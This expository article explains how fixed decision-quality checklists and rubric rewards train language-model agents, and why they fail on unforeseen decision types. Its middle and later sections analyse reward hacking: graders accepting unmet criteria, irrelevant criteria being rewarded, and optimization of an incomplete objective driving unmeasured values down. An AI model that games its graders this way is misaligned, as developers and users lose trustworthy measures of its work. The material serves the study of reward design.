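# How fixed decision-quality checklists fail on kinds of decision their authors did not foresee

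## What a decision-quality checklist is and how it trains an agent

A decision-quality checklist is a list of yes-or-no criteria for grading how well someone made a decision, given what they could have known at the time. Consultants use these checklists to review a company's choices before it commits to them. AI developers use lists of the same form to train language models. The model answers a task, a grader checks the answer against the criteria, and the score becomes a reward that makes high-scoring answers more likely. The same method can train an agent, a model that carries out tasks somewhat independently, to make decisions such as which supplier to choose or whether to recall a product.

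A fixed checklist contains only the considerations its authors thought of, and a working agent eventually meets a kind of decision they did not foresee. The resulting harm is hard to estimate precisely because most measurements of checklist training come from graded answers to medical and scientific questions, and few come from agents' decisions.

### Why the grade leaves out the outcome

A 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation itself. His physician goes ahead, and the man dies. If the life expectancy of 70 applies only to patients who survive the operation, he could expect 0.92 × 15, or 13.8, more years of life with it and ten without it. The decision was defensible given what was known before the operation, and his death does not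 change that.

People find this hard to accept in practice. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 undergraduates to rate the physician's decision in this case from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Baron and Hershey had picked the 8% to make the choice look difficult, so middling ratings are expected, but the gap between the two averages is an error. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending, and found a larger effect. Even among those who said that outcomes should not count, the effect was about 0.64 of a standard deviation. In a variant of the question in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey dataset on more than 2,000 people, ratings were similarly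 higher after success (1.66) than after failure (0.88).

Outcomes can be evidence of how good a decision was. Baron and Hershey accept them as a clue when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew, but a grader who can read all the information the agent had needs that clue less. Outcomes are also more informative when a decision is repeated many times, because luck evens out. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide for leaders, gives the example of poker, where the right play may win only 51% of the time and still make money over many hands. A company that chooses a main supplier once every five years makes too few of these choices for luck to even out.

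Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, addresses the same problem for language models. An answer key of correct choices would avoid the luck, but Helzner could not produce a credible one for the study's insurance-claims decisions because experts are costly to consult and disagree with one another. Helzner instead measures whether a model's choices are consistent with one another in the way that expected-utility theory requires. A checklist also needs no answer key. It grades the decision process as far as the answer shows it, and somebody has to write down beforehand what a good process contains.

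### The six requirements and the weakest link

The best-known list comes from decision analysis, the discipline that applies probabilities and explicit values to difficult choices. *Decision Quality* (Spetzler, Winter and Meyer, 2016) lists six requirements. The table below pairs each requirement with a criterion that might apply when a manufacturer asks an agent to recommend a supplier. The criteria and weights are invented for illustration.

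| Requirement | What it covers | Example criterion for choosing a supplier | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate frame | The purpose and scope of the decision, and what the decision maker takes as given | States which purchases the contract will cover | 3 |
| Creative alternatives | Feasible courses of action that differ in ways that matter | Compares at least three suppliers that could deliver the part | 4 |
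| Relevant and reliable information | Material facts from trustworthy sources, with uncertainty expressed as probabilities | Gives each supplier's chance of late delivery and the evidence for it | 4 |
| Clear values and tradeoffs | What the decision maker wants, and how much of one aim to give up for another | States how much more the buyer would pay for reliable delivery | 3 |
| Sound reasoning | The step from alternatives, information and values to a choice | Shows why the chosen supplier offers more of what the buyer wants | 4 |
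| Commitment to action | The people and steps that turn the choice into action | Names the person who will sign the contract | 2 |

The frame defines the question. Alternatives, information and values describe what the decision maker can do, what they know and what they want, and reasoning combines the three. The last requirement is included because an intention has little practical value if nobody carries it out.

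*Closing the Decision Quality Gap* (2024) compares the six requirements to links in a chain, because a decision can be no better than its weakest requirement. Careful analysis does not make up for addressing the wrong problem. In one case, engineers at a Canadian oil company had developed a way to extract bitumen from deep underground and kept proposing a demonstration plant with its own refinery. The company's decision board insisted on other alternatives, and the analysis then found the most value in a plan that used the new extraction method but left the refining to other firms. The weak link before the board stepped in was the set of alternatives, and more study of the engineers' single proposal would not have fixed it.

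Strategic Decisions Group's *Slider Scale for Decision Quality* (2016), a one-page tool from the consulting firm behind the framework, rates each requirement from 0 to 100%, where 100% is the point at which further improvement would take more effort than it is worth. The work needed to reach that point therefore depends on the decision. An order for office paper reaches it in minutes, while choosing the site of a new factory may take months. Spetzler and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the number of alternatives. They argue that four are likely to be better than three, but twenty are not obviously better than four, because someone has to analyse each one.

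Consulting experience and cases like the one above support the six requirements, but they are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison of decisions made with and without them. The National Academies guide gives a different list, of four characteristics it considers universal: factual competence, value competence, practicality and adaptivity. Adaptivity means that the process allows a change of course when new information arrives. It has no link of its own in the six-link chain, and although it could fit under the frame or commitment, a checklist writer working from the six links could easily leave it out. The guide also warns that the specifics of a good decision vary significantly by situation.

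### From requirements to a score

In machine learning, a written set of grading criteria is called a rubric. The criteria are usually weighted, and a checklist is a rubric with yes-or-no criteria. Turning a requirement into yes-or-no criteria makes it practical to grade thousands of answers, but it removes some of the requirement's meaning. For example, the 100% point for alternatives depends on the stakes, but "at least three suppliers" stays at three whether the contract is worth ten thousand dollars or a hundred million.

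The standard method for turning verdicts into a reward comes from Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*. A grader, in their case another language model, checks each criterion *j* and returns a verdict *c* of 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not. Each criterion has a weight *w*. The reward *r* is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all criteria:

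$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Dividing the points earned by the points available keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so that tasks with long and short checklists are comparable. Suppose an answer to the supplier task meets every criterion in the table except the one on values. It earns 17 of 20 points, a reward of 0.85. Under the weakest-link rule the same answer would do badly, because nobody can tell whether the recommended supplier suits a buyer whose priorities are unknown. A weighted sum lets the criteria an answer meets make up for one it fails, so a developer who wants to apply the weakest-link rule needs a different method of aggregation, the step that combines the verdicts into one number.

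Gunjal and colleagues had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, guided by a reference answer. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. Each criterion's label set its weight in the formula: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls, which are common errors that the answer should avoid. One question, about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours, comes close to a real decision. An essential criterion checks the choice itself by requiring a recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents, and an important one checks the reasoning by requiring an explanation of why only part of the deficit is corrected at first.

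Models trained with rubrics did better than models whose grader rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The largest relative gain was 31% on HealthBench, a test of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. In the variant that performed best overall, the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single rating instead of using the formula, so the result supports written criteria more strongly than the weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues leave dialogue, tool use and other agent tasks to later work.

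Large developers have since adopted the general approach. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but notes that the documentation is often partial. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for example, describes rubric-guided training data for tasks that are hard to verify because no test case or exact answer settles whether the model succeeded.

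### How training uses the score

Reinforcement learning uses a reward to make some of a model's behaviour more probable and some less. Gunjal and colleagues used a common version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For every question, the model wrote 16 answers, the grader scored them all, and the algorithm compared each score with the others.

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, set out the calculation. Each answer receives an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

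$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

The small constant *ε* only prevents division by zero. If four answers to the supplier task earn rewards of 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55, the average is 0.70 and the standard deviation is about 0.11. The advantages are then roughly 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so training makes the first two answers more probable and the last two less probable.

Several consequences matter to anyone who writes a checklist:

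- Only differences within the group count. A criterion that all the answers meet raises every reward equally and drops out when the algorithm subtracts the average.
- Small differences can have large effects. Because the formula divides by the spread, a group whose answers differ only in whether they name the person who signs produces advantages as large as a group that differs in the quality of its reasoning.
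- The advantage belongs to the whole answer. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), a theoretical analysis, works through the consequences of giving every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer the same advantage. Passages that no criterion examined therefore receive the same push as the passages that earned the points.

If all the answers in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. This happens often. In mathematics training with right-or-wrong rewards, He and colleagues found that 28–45% of training batches gave no usable signal, and ordinary measures such as accuracy did not reveal the problem. Weighted checklist scores can take more than two values, so exact ties are probably rarer, but they have the same effect.

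### Coverage gaps and grader errors

A decision type is a family of decisions in which the same considerations matter. Choosing a supplier and recalling a product are different types. The chance of late delivery is central to choosing a supplier but matters little in a recall, where it matters who could be hurt before a warning reaches them. A coverage gap is a consideration that matters to a decision but that no criterion checks. If a developer used the supplier checklist to grade recalls, the danger to customers would be a coverage gap.

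A checklist can also have gaps on familiar kinds of decision. Two answers to the supplier task could meet the same criteria, while only one points out that two of the three suppliers buy the part from the same factory. That could decide the choice, since a fire at the factory would cut off supply from both. The two answers would still get the same reward, so training would not favour the better one.

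A grader error looks similar from outside, but it happens when the checklist has a relevant criterion and the grader misjudges whether the answer meets it. The information criterion in the table requires an answer to state the chance of late delivery and give evidence for it. If an answer gives "10%" with no source and the grader marks the criterion as met, the agent earns points for an unsupported number and may learn to produce more of them.

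In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate the two problems experimentally, again with medical and scientific answers. To isolate grader error, they keep the answers and the rubric fixed and compare the training grader's verdicts with those of three stronger models. To find weaknesses in the rubric, they compare strong graders that use it with strong graders that judge overall quality without seeing it.

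Graders vary widely in reliability. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate graders with the majority verdict of the three stronger models, GPT-OSS-120B agreed on about 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used as their grader, agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Among the medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini judged the model had newly learned to satisfy, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. In the most common error, about a third of all cases, a criterion demanded two things and the grader accepted one, as in the delivery example.

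A better grader or a more precisely worded criterion reduces errors of this kind. Neither fixes a coverage gap, because even a perfect grader judges a decision only on the criteria it is given. When a bad decision has scored well, the first question is therefore whether any criterion addressed what went wrong. The answer is not always clear. If the supplier checklist had included a general criterion such as "considers the main risks", one reviewer could say that it covered the shared factory and the grader missed it, while another could say that the wording gave the grader no reason to look.

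## What goes wrong when a checklist meets an unfamiliar decision

A checklist that suits one type of decision can fail on another in three ways. It can omit something that matters to the new decision, award points for irrelevant material, or reward behaviour that used to be sensible but now does damage. The last two faults lie in criteria already on the list, so a reviewer who looks only for missing items will not find them.

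The case for worrying about these faults rests largely on worked examples and mathematical models, with some measurements from medical rubrics and simulated tasks.

### Missing, irrelevant and reversed criteria

In 2009 a US Airways Airbus A320 hit birds soon after leaving LaGuardia airport and lost thrust in both engines. The crew turned to the Engine Dual Failure checklist. It listed steps for pilots rather than criteria for grading them, but its writers also had to decide in advance what would matter. According to *A320, vicinity LaGuardia New York USA, 2009*, an accident summary, Airbus had assumed that such a failure would happen above 20,000 feet, where aircraft spend most of their flying time, and had not considered a version for low altitude. According to the official findings, on the website of the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2025), this was the most applicable checklist the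 crew had, but it "did not fully apply".

The crew needed a shorter checklist for a failure close to the ground, but nobody had written one. The checklist they had included steps that could not help. The NTSB, which investigates US air accidents, found that the first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to relight engines in which combustion had never stopped.

Rubrics often omit requirements even when the people writing them know exactly what they are grading. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) used five language models to look for flaws in the criteria that physicians had written for 525 clinical conversations. For 89.1% of the conversations, a majority of the models reported that the rubric omitted a requirement implied by the prompt. This figure probably overstates how many rubrics have serious gaps, since a model that looks for something missing can usually think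 of something. The models also disagreed about which criteria and rubrics had which flaws, with agreement of only 0.08 to 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Still, these physicians could read the conversations they were writing criteria for, an advantage that someone applying an existing checklist to a new type of decision does not have.

Irrelevant criteria are easier to spot. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that awards points for five academic citations in a haiku about winter. The paper connects this fault to construct-irrelevant variance, an older term from educational testing for score differences caused by something other than what the test is supposed to measure. With GRPO, such a criterion has no effect as long as every answer fails it. But if a model occasionally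 adds citations to its haikus, training will make them more frequent.

Medical educators have met a milder version of this problem. In *Comparison of a dichotomous versus trichotomous checklist for neonatal intubation*, a study of how doctors insert breathing tubes in newborns, the most experienced doctors earned lower checklist scores but did well on overall ratings. Experts may assess a situation quickly and skip preparation steps that earn points, although this could leave them unprepared if the procedure proves difficult. Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) found that checklist scores in practical psychiatry examinations did not rise with expertise (*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*). In some other examinations, however, checklist scores rose with training about as reliably as overall ratings did.

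Meeting a criterion can also make a decision worse. When a company plans a purchase months ahead, gathering more information usually improves the decision, but in an emergency it delays action. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test for AI agents that advise patients, has an exception for this in its rubric. An agent gets low marks if it makes suggestions before asking the patient any relevant question, but graders must not penalise a lack of questions when symptoms such as chest pain or signs of a stroke clearly call for emergency care.

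The exception matters because emergencies can make up a large share of the cases. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) uses 453 HealthBench conversations about emergency referral, sorted by the majority view of physicians into 139 emergencies, 134 non-emergencies and 180 conditional cases, where the right advice depended on facts still to be established. The criterion of asking for missing risk factors before a decision belongs to the conditional cases. If a developer applied it to all 453, it would suit about 40% of them and reward delay in the 139 emergencies. In both of these medical examples the authors knew that emergencies would come up, but authors cannot write an exception for a type of decision they have not thought of.

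### A product recall graded with a supplier checklist

An invented example shows how these faults can combine. A manufacturer learns that there is a 20% chance of a defect in a product it sells. It can recall the product now, keep selling it, or pause sales and run a test that will show whether the defect exists.

| Option | Cost if there is no defect (80%) | Cost if there is a defect (20%) | Expected cost |
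|---|---|---|---|
| Recall now | $4 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| Keep selling | nothing | $30 million | $6 million |
| Pause sales and test | $0.5 million | $4.5 million | $1.3 million |

The test is the best option by a wide margin. If a conclusive test were free, the expected cost would be 20% of $4 million, or $0.8 million, which is $3.2 million less than an immediate recall. It would therefore be worth paying up to $3.2 million for the test, which costs $0.5 million. The conclusion does not depend much on the 20% estimate, because testing has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of a defect is between about 2% and 87.5%.

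Now suppose that a developer grades this decision with a ten-item checklist for choosing suppliers, in which every item has the same weight. Six of the items also make sense for a recall. They require an answer to:

- say what the decision covers
- compare at least three options
- give the chance of a bad outcome
- state what the company wants to protect
- give a reason for the recommendation
- name the person who will carry it out

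The other four concern delivery records, unit prices, spare capacity and contract length.

Answers A and B both mention the test and meet the six items that apply. Answer A recommends an immediate recall because that is certain to remove the danger. It also discusses the delivery records and unit prices of the company's suppliers, which are irrelevant to the recall but meet two more items. Answer B recommends the test and leaves the suppliers out. A scores 8 out of 10 and B scores 6, so the answer that costs the company $2.7 million more gets the higher reward. If A and B were the only two answers in a GRPO group, their advantages would be about +1 and −1, and training would make answers like A more probable.

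The checklist has no item for whether the company could learn something useful before committing itself, or for whether the recommended option is better than the others. Without the four irrelevant supplier items, A and B would therefore tie at 6 out of 6, and the agent would learn nothing from the pair. Those items break the tie in favour of the worse answer.

A developer who noticed the omission might add the criterion "recommends a test before acting". This would be right for the recall as described, but it could be wrong if customers were already using the product and a defect would cause further harm during the test. The expected cost of testing first would rise by 20% of that harm, and an immediate recall would be cheaper once the harm exceeded $13.5 million. Above that amount, the new criterion would reward the wrong answer, so repairing this checklist, which a later section attempts,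 takes more than one extra item.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that naming the missing consideration is also not enough if it carries little weight, because points from easier criteria can make up for failing it. Aich and colleagues illustrate this with a badly weighted rubric for a memo on whether to freeze the software project Palisade for external review. The correct filename, a reported error figure and clear headings earn five points each, while the right recommendation earns one. A memo with the wrong recommendation can still earn 15 of the 16 points, or 94%.

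Real rubrics can come close to this. Aich and colleagues examined 60 rubrics that human experts had written for professional and command-line tasks, and calculated how much of its score an answer could keep if it failed one essential criterion and met all the others. In the worst case for each rubric, the answer kept 95% on average. Ten of the 48 rubrics whose weights could be compared with importance tended to give more weight to the less essential criteria. A language model playing five expert roles decided which criteria were essential, so these figures depend on how accurate its judgments were.

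### How optimization can make an omission worse

The recall example compares two finished answers, but training keeps changing the agent in whatever direction increases the reward. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a mathematical model to work out what this can lead to when the objective is incomplete.

In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world but gives the agent an objective that mentions only *J* of them. More of any attribute makes the person better off. However, every attribute also draws on a shared limit, such as a budget or the time available, and none can fall below its own floor. If *s* stands for the levels of the attributes, *Ũ* for the agent's objective, *C* for the use of the shared resource and *b* for the floors, the agent's problem is:

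$$\max_s \ \tilde{U}(s_1,\dots,s_J) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(s_1,\dots,s_L) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ s_i \ge b_i \text{ for every } i$$

The person's real utility *U* depends on all *L* attributes, but the agent's objective contains only the first *J*.

By Theorem 1, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor in any final state that the agent's optimization settles on. If one were above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute that the objective mentions. This would increase the objective, so the state could not have been final. Even if nothing penalizes the unmentioned attributes, the agent lowers them because they use a resource that would increase the objective elsewhere.

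Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content-recommendation platform. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Because diversity and well-being are hard to measure, the designer asks the system to increase only revenue and engagement quality.

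In a numerical example, all four floors are zero, revenue and engagement quality start at 3, and diversity and well-being start at 6. The squares of these values add up to 90, which leaves a little slack. The table shows one route the agent could take, in which it uses the slack first and then takes equally from diversity and well-being.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Measured total | True total |
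|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Slack used up | 3.74 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best possible state | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| True total back at its starting level | 6.68 | 2.32 | 13.4 | 18 |
| Optimization complete | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Over the whole process, the measured total rises from 6 to 14.1, while the true total falls from 18 to 14.1. The best possible true total is 20. Both totals rise at first, so a designer who checked the system early would see real improvement. On this route, the true total doesn't drop below its starting value until the agent has made about 90% of its measured gain, so the entire net loss comes from the last 10%.

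The loss stops at 14.1 because the floors are at zero. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which low enough floors allow unlimited losses. For any level of true utility, however low, the set of states that are feasible under the resource limit and at least that good for the person must be compact. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. If the condition holds, optimizing any incomplete objective eventually pushes true utility down to the chosen level or below, provided that the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. The converse also holds, so without compactness there is no such guarantee of harm.

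Diminishing returns are one way to meet the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove, under some further technical assumptions, that the sets are compact if each additional unit of an attribute brings less benefit for the resource it uses and that benefit eventually approaches zero. The agent keeps giving up more of what has become scarce to gain a little more of what is already plentiful.

The harm from omitting an attribute depends heavily on how far it can fall. If the platform had started with all four attributes at 1, the same optimization would have raised the true total from 4 to 14.1, even though diversity and well-being still ended at zero. Leaving customer safety off a checklist is riskier than leaving off neat formatting, because safety can get very much worse, while even the worst formatting does limited damage.

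### When an omission does no harm

The theorems depend on the named and unnamed attributes competing for the same resource. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) contains a similar result for employees. In its model, a worker's costs depend only on the total attention given to all tasks, so higher pay for one task draws some attention away from the others. This argument would not apply if the tasks did not compete for attention.

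The recall example has no such built-in competition. A third answer could combine A's passage on suppliers with B's recommendation and also score 8 out of 10. The reward directly favours the supplier material, not the recall. Training would turn the agent away from the test only if sampled answers with supplier material recommended a recall more often than those without it. A tight word limit could create a trade-off, since an answer that used more words on suppliers would have fewer left for comparing the options.

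Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that an incomplete objective is safe if the agent leaves the unmentioned attributes as they are and the objective values the named ones correctly. On the content platform, the agent would then stop once it had used up the slack, giving a true total of 19.5 instead of 18. They acknowledge that it is hard to keep an agent from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. The later discussion of revising criteria covers another of their remedies, updating the objective over time.

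Another condition is strong optimization. The platform's users are better off for much of the process, and light training on a checklist may likewise stop before it does harm. In *Autorubric* (2026), 50 training steps with rubric rewards barely changed a language model. On a separate test of instruction following, the model did at least as well as before on eight of nine types of instruction. This evidence is encouraging but limited. Punctuation was among the largest gains on that test, and during training the model improved most on style, phrasing and format, while still failing some criteria about content and facts.

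It also matters which answers the checklist gets wrong. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified form of training with one prompt and exact calculations of each update. They prove that incorrect rewards have almost no effect if they apply only to answers that the model is very unlikely to give at the start. A checklist could therefore safely omit a penalty for inventing test results if the model practically never invented any. However, the probability that counts as low enough shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. An overrated answer also generally does not become more probable if its reward is still below the model's initial average reward. Some errors even help, because too low a reward for a mediocre but common answer can stop the model from settling on it.

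The size of the omission matters too. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and bedroom, it can never raise its reward while leaving the house worse off, because an extra rewarded room is worth at least as much as the unrewarded kitchen. If the owner rewards only the attic, the robot earns more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. As a rule of thumb, omissions are safe if everything left out matters less in total than any single included item. The recall checklist doesn't meet this condition, because the choice it leaves out, the test over the recall, is worth $2.7 million and the supplier items it includes are worth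 nothing.

Few useful checklists could pass a strict version of the test. Skalse and colleagues call a reward "hackable" if it can ever rise while the true value falls. They prove that when an agent may choose its actions at random with any probabilities, a reward is unhackable only if either it or the true value is the same whatever the agent does. Language models normally choose their words at random in this way. Failing the test therefore shows that harm is possible, but gives little indication of how likely it is. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) gives some idea of the likelihood by reporting how agents behaved in simulated environments when trained on nine deliberately flawed rewards. Some of these gave the right considerations the wrong weights, and others measured them over too narrow a range. By Skalse and colleagues' count, the flawed reward led to hacking in five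 of the nine settings.

An omission can also be harmless because good reasoning meets the unnamed standard anyway. Suppose an agent learned from supplier decisions to estimate the cost of every option before recommending one. It might do the same for a recall and choose the test, even though no criterion mentioned tests. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) proposes that habits such as precision and step-by-step justification could carry over to other tasks that reward them. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) provides some supporting evidence. Three models trained with rubrics for general conversation improved on 1,000 health conversations, which a model graded against physicians' criteria.

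Higher average scores can hide losses on particular qualities. Mahmoud and colleagues found lower factual correctness in a model whose rubric scores had risen. A general habit also helps only with considerations the agent thinks to include. An agent that always compares costs will choose the test if the test is among its options and it knows roughly what each option costs. But comparing suppliers gives it little practice in asking who could be hurt during the test.

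## Choosing how specific the criteria should be

The supplier checklist failed on the recall partly because four of its ten criteria were specific, meaning each named a concrete feature of one decision type, such as delivery records. General criteria, such as "weighs real alternatives", would have applied to both decisions, but they leave more for the grader to interpret. Criteria can also fall between the two. For medical answers, *RubricRAG* (2026) compares five criteria that apply to every question, 37 that apply to many, and others that apply to only one.

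Most of the evidence on which level of specificity works best comes from classrooms and from models' graded answers to test questions. A forecasting experiment comes closest to an agent's decisions. None of these studies measured how well a fixed checklist written for one type of decision worked on another.

### What each kind does well

Specific criteria leave graders less to decide. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method for training with rubrics, gives the example of an answer about why water expands when it freezes. The grader only has to look for a mention of hydrogen bonding if the criterion requires one, but has to know the science if the criterion requires a "scientifically accurate explanation".

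Zhang and colleagues compared the verdicts of four language models with those of a fifth, Claude Sonnet 4. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the four models' agreement with Sonnet 4 averaged 0.72 for criteria that contained the necessary knowledge and 0.61 for criteria that left the grader to supply it. Each of the four agreed with Sonnet 4 less on the second kind, but the size of the difference is uncertain because only 59 of the 5,386 items were of that kind.

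Graders can also agree with one another and still be wrong. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubric wording made model graders agree more with one another but no more with human graders. A developer therefore needs some human verdicts for comparison to tell whether a more specific criterion is better.

Specific criteria are also harder to satisfy with vague text. An agent can meet the criterion "considers the main risks" by writing that it has weighed the risks carefully, a sentence that would fit almost any decision. To meet a criterion on each supplier's chance of late delivery, it has to give figures and evidence. It could invent them, but a grader with access to the sources could check them.

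The main advantage of general criteria is that they still apply when an agent faces a kind of decision that nobody foresaw. Under a fixed checklist, they are the only criteria on which the agent can earn credit for anything relevant to that decision. For example, a criterion about late delivery is useless for a recall, but "compares options that differ in ways that matter" applies to both.

### The debate among teachers

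Teachers have argued for decades about how specific a rubric should be, because they want learners to do well on tasks the rubric's author never saw. In *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (1997), an article for the educators' association ASCD, the testing specialist James Popham criticised both criteria that are too specific and criteria that are too general.

One test showed students a cross-section of a vacuum bottle and asked which materials people had to invent before such bottles could be widely used. Every scoring criterion concerned that picture. Popham accepted that criteria like these speed up scoring and help scorers agree, but he considered them worthless for teaching because no teacher could plan lessons around them. At the other extreme, some publishers defined the highest level of work as little more than "a superior response", which gives students no idea what makes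 a response superior.

Popham recommended three to five criteria, each covering a key, teachable attribute of the skill. The example rubric for drawing graphs used accuracy and the quality of the title and of the axis and interval labels. These criteria apply to almost any graph, and a scorer can check them by looking at it. Popham advised rubric writers to put usefulness for teaching ahead of agreement among scorers when they had to choose.

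Later specialists take a similar view. In *Should rubrics be assignment-specific?*, Suskie (2018) reports that the experts covered in a literature review for a handbook chapter unanimously preferred general rubrics. They argued that a task-specific rubric teaches students to do one task and not much more. They also warned against rubrics that are too general, such as a single writing rubric for an entire college. Many suggested a separate rubric for each family of related assignments, since academic writing in the humanities is often expansive while business writing has to be succinct. These families correspond roughly to decision types.

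These recommendations rest more on expert opinion than on measurement. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014), in *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity*, point out that there is little experimental research on whether rubrics measure the intended skills. Several studies they review found that graders with rubrics were reliable. In another, the mechanics of students' writing influenced graders more than its content did, even with a rubric.

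The educators' main argument also applies to agents, because training on a checklist is a form of teaching, and the developer wants the agent to apply what it learns to later decisions. Popham's willingness to give up agreement among scorers applies less well. A lenient scorer raises a student's mark on one essay, but a model in training writes thousands of answers and becomes more likely to repeat whatever the grader wrongly accepts, as the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues showed.

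### Writing the detail in advance

Lawmakers face a similar choice. A speed limit is a rule, because lawmakers settle its content before anyone drives. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for those who judge them later. Because lawmakers write a rule once but a standard must be interpreted in every case, writing the detail in advance is worthwhile when the same situation recurs often.

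The same reasoning gives a break-even point for a checklist. Suppose that experts need 40 hours to write specific criteria for one decision type. With those criteria, they spend 0.4 hours less per decision on adjudication, which here means settling what a general criterion requires in the case at hand. The number of decisions needed to recover the cost is:

$$n = \frac{40}{0.4} = 100$$

A purchasing department that makes 20 decisions of the same kind each week will make 100 in five weeks, while a company that chooses a main supplier once every five years would need 500 years to make that many.

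The time saved depends on how often experts review decisions. In training, a model does most of the grading. If experts review only one decision in fifty and save two hours on each, the average saving is 0.04 hours per decision, and it takes 1,000 decisions to recover the time spent on the criteria.

Unfamiliar decisions can cancel the saving. Suppose the specific checklist saves 0.4 hours on a familiar decision but adds four hours to an unfamiliar one, because experts have to work out why a bad answer scored well. If 5% of decisions are unfamiliar, the average saving falls to 0.18 hours and the break-even point rises to about 222 decisions. If more than about 9% are unfamiliar, the checklist never breaks even.

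Kaplow also separates how detailed a law is from when its content is settled, and returns to this distinction in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). A checklist criterion can likewise be simple and widely applicable yet leave the grader little to interpret. "Gives the chance that the recommended option fails, and the evidence for it" applies equally well to choosing a supplier and recalling a product. "Considers the main risks" is just as broad, but the grader has to decide what it means each time. Much of the agreement between graders that specific criteria bring comes from precise wording, which general criteria can also have.

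Some precise requirements hold across many decisions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, distinguishes two kinds of criteria. Some come from the task itself and are valid only for that task, while others rest on outside knowledge, such as statutes or financial guidelines, and stay the same from task to task. A company rule that two directors must approve any spending above $1 million would be a criterion of the second kind. It is exact, and it applies to both a supplier contract and a recall.

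### Training experiments with both kinds

Li, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, compared the two kinds directly. They trained a small language model (4 billion parameters) on about 100,000 questions from ten subject areas and changed only how the grader arrived at the reward. In one version, the grader used criteria that another model had written for each question, about eleven on average. In a second, it applied the same general criteria, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity, to every question. In a third, it gave an overall score without any criteria. The table shows the trained models' scores on seven tests, where higher is better.

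| Test | Question-specific criteria | General criteria | No criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 54.9 | 45.7 | 34.2 |
| Health conversations (HealthBench) | 41.5 | 46.0 | 44.4 |
| Writing (WritingBench) | 38.2 | 39.2 | 38.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.0 | 86.1 | 86.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 34.8 | 34.8 | 33.5 |
| Programming (MBPP+) | 63.2 | 61.9 | 62.2 |
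| Academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 49.4 | 49.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 52.7 | 51.8 | 49.5 |

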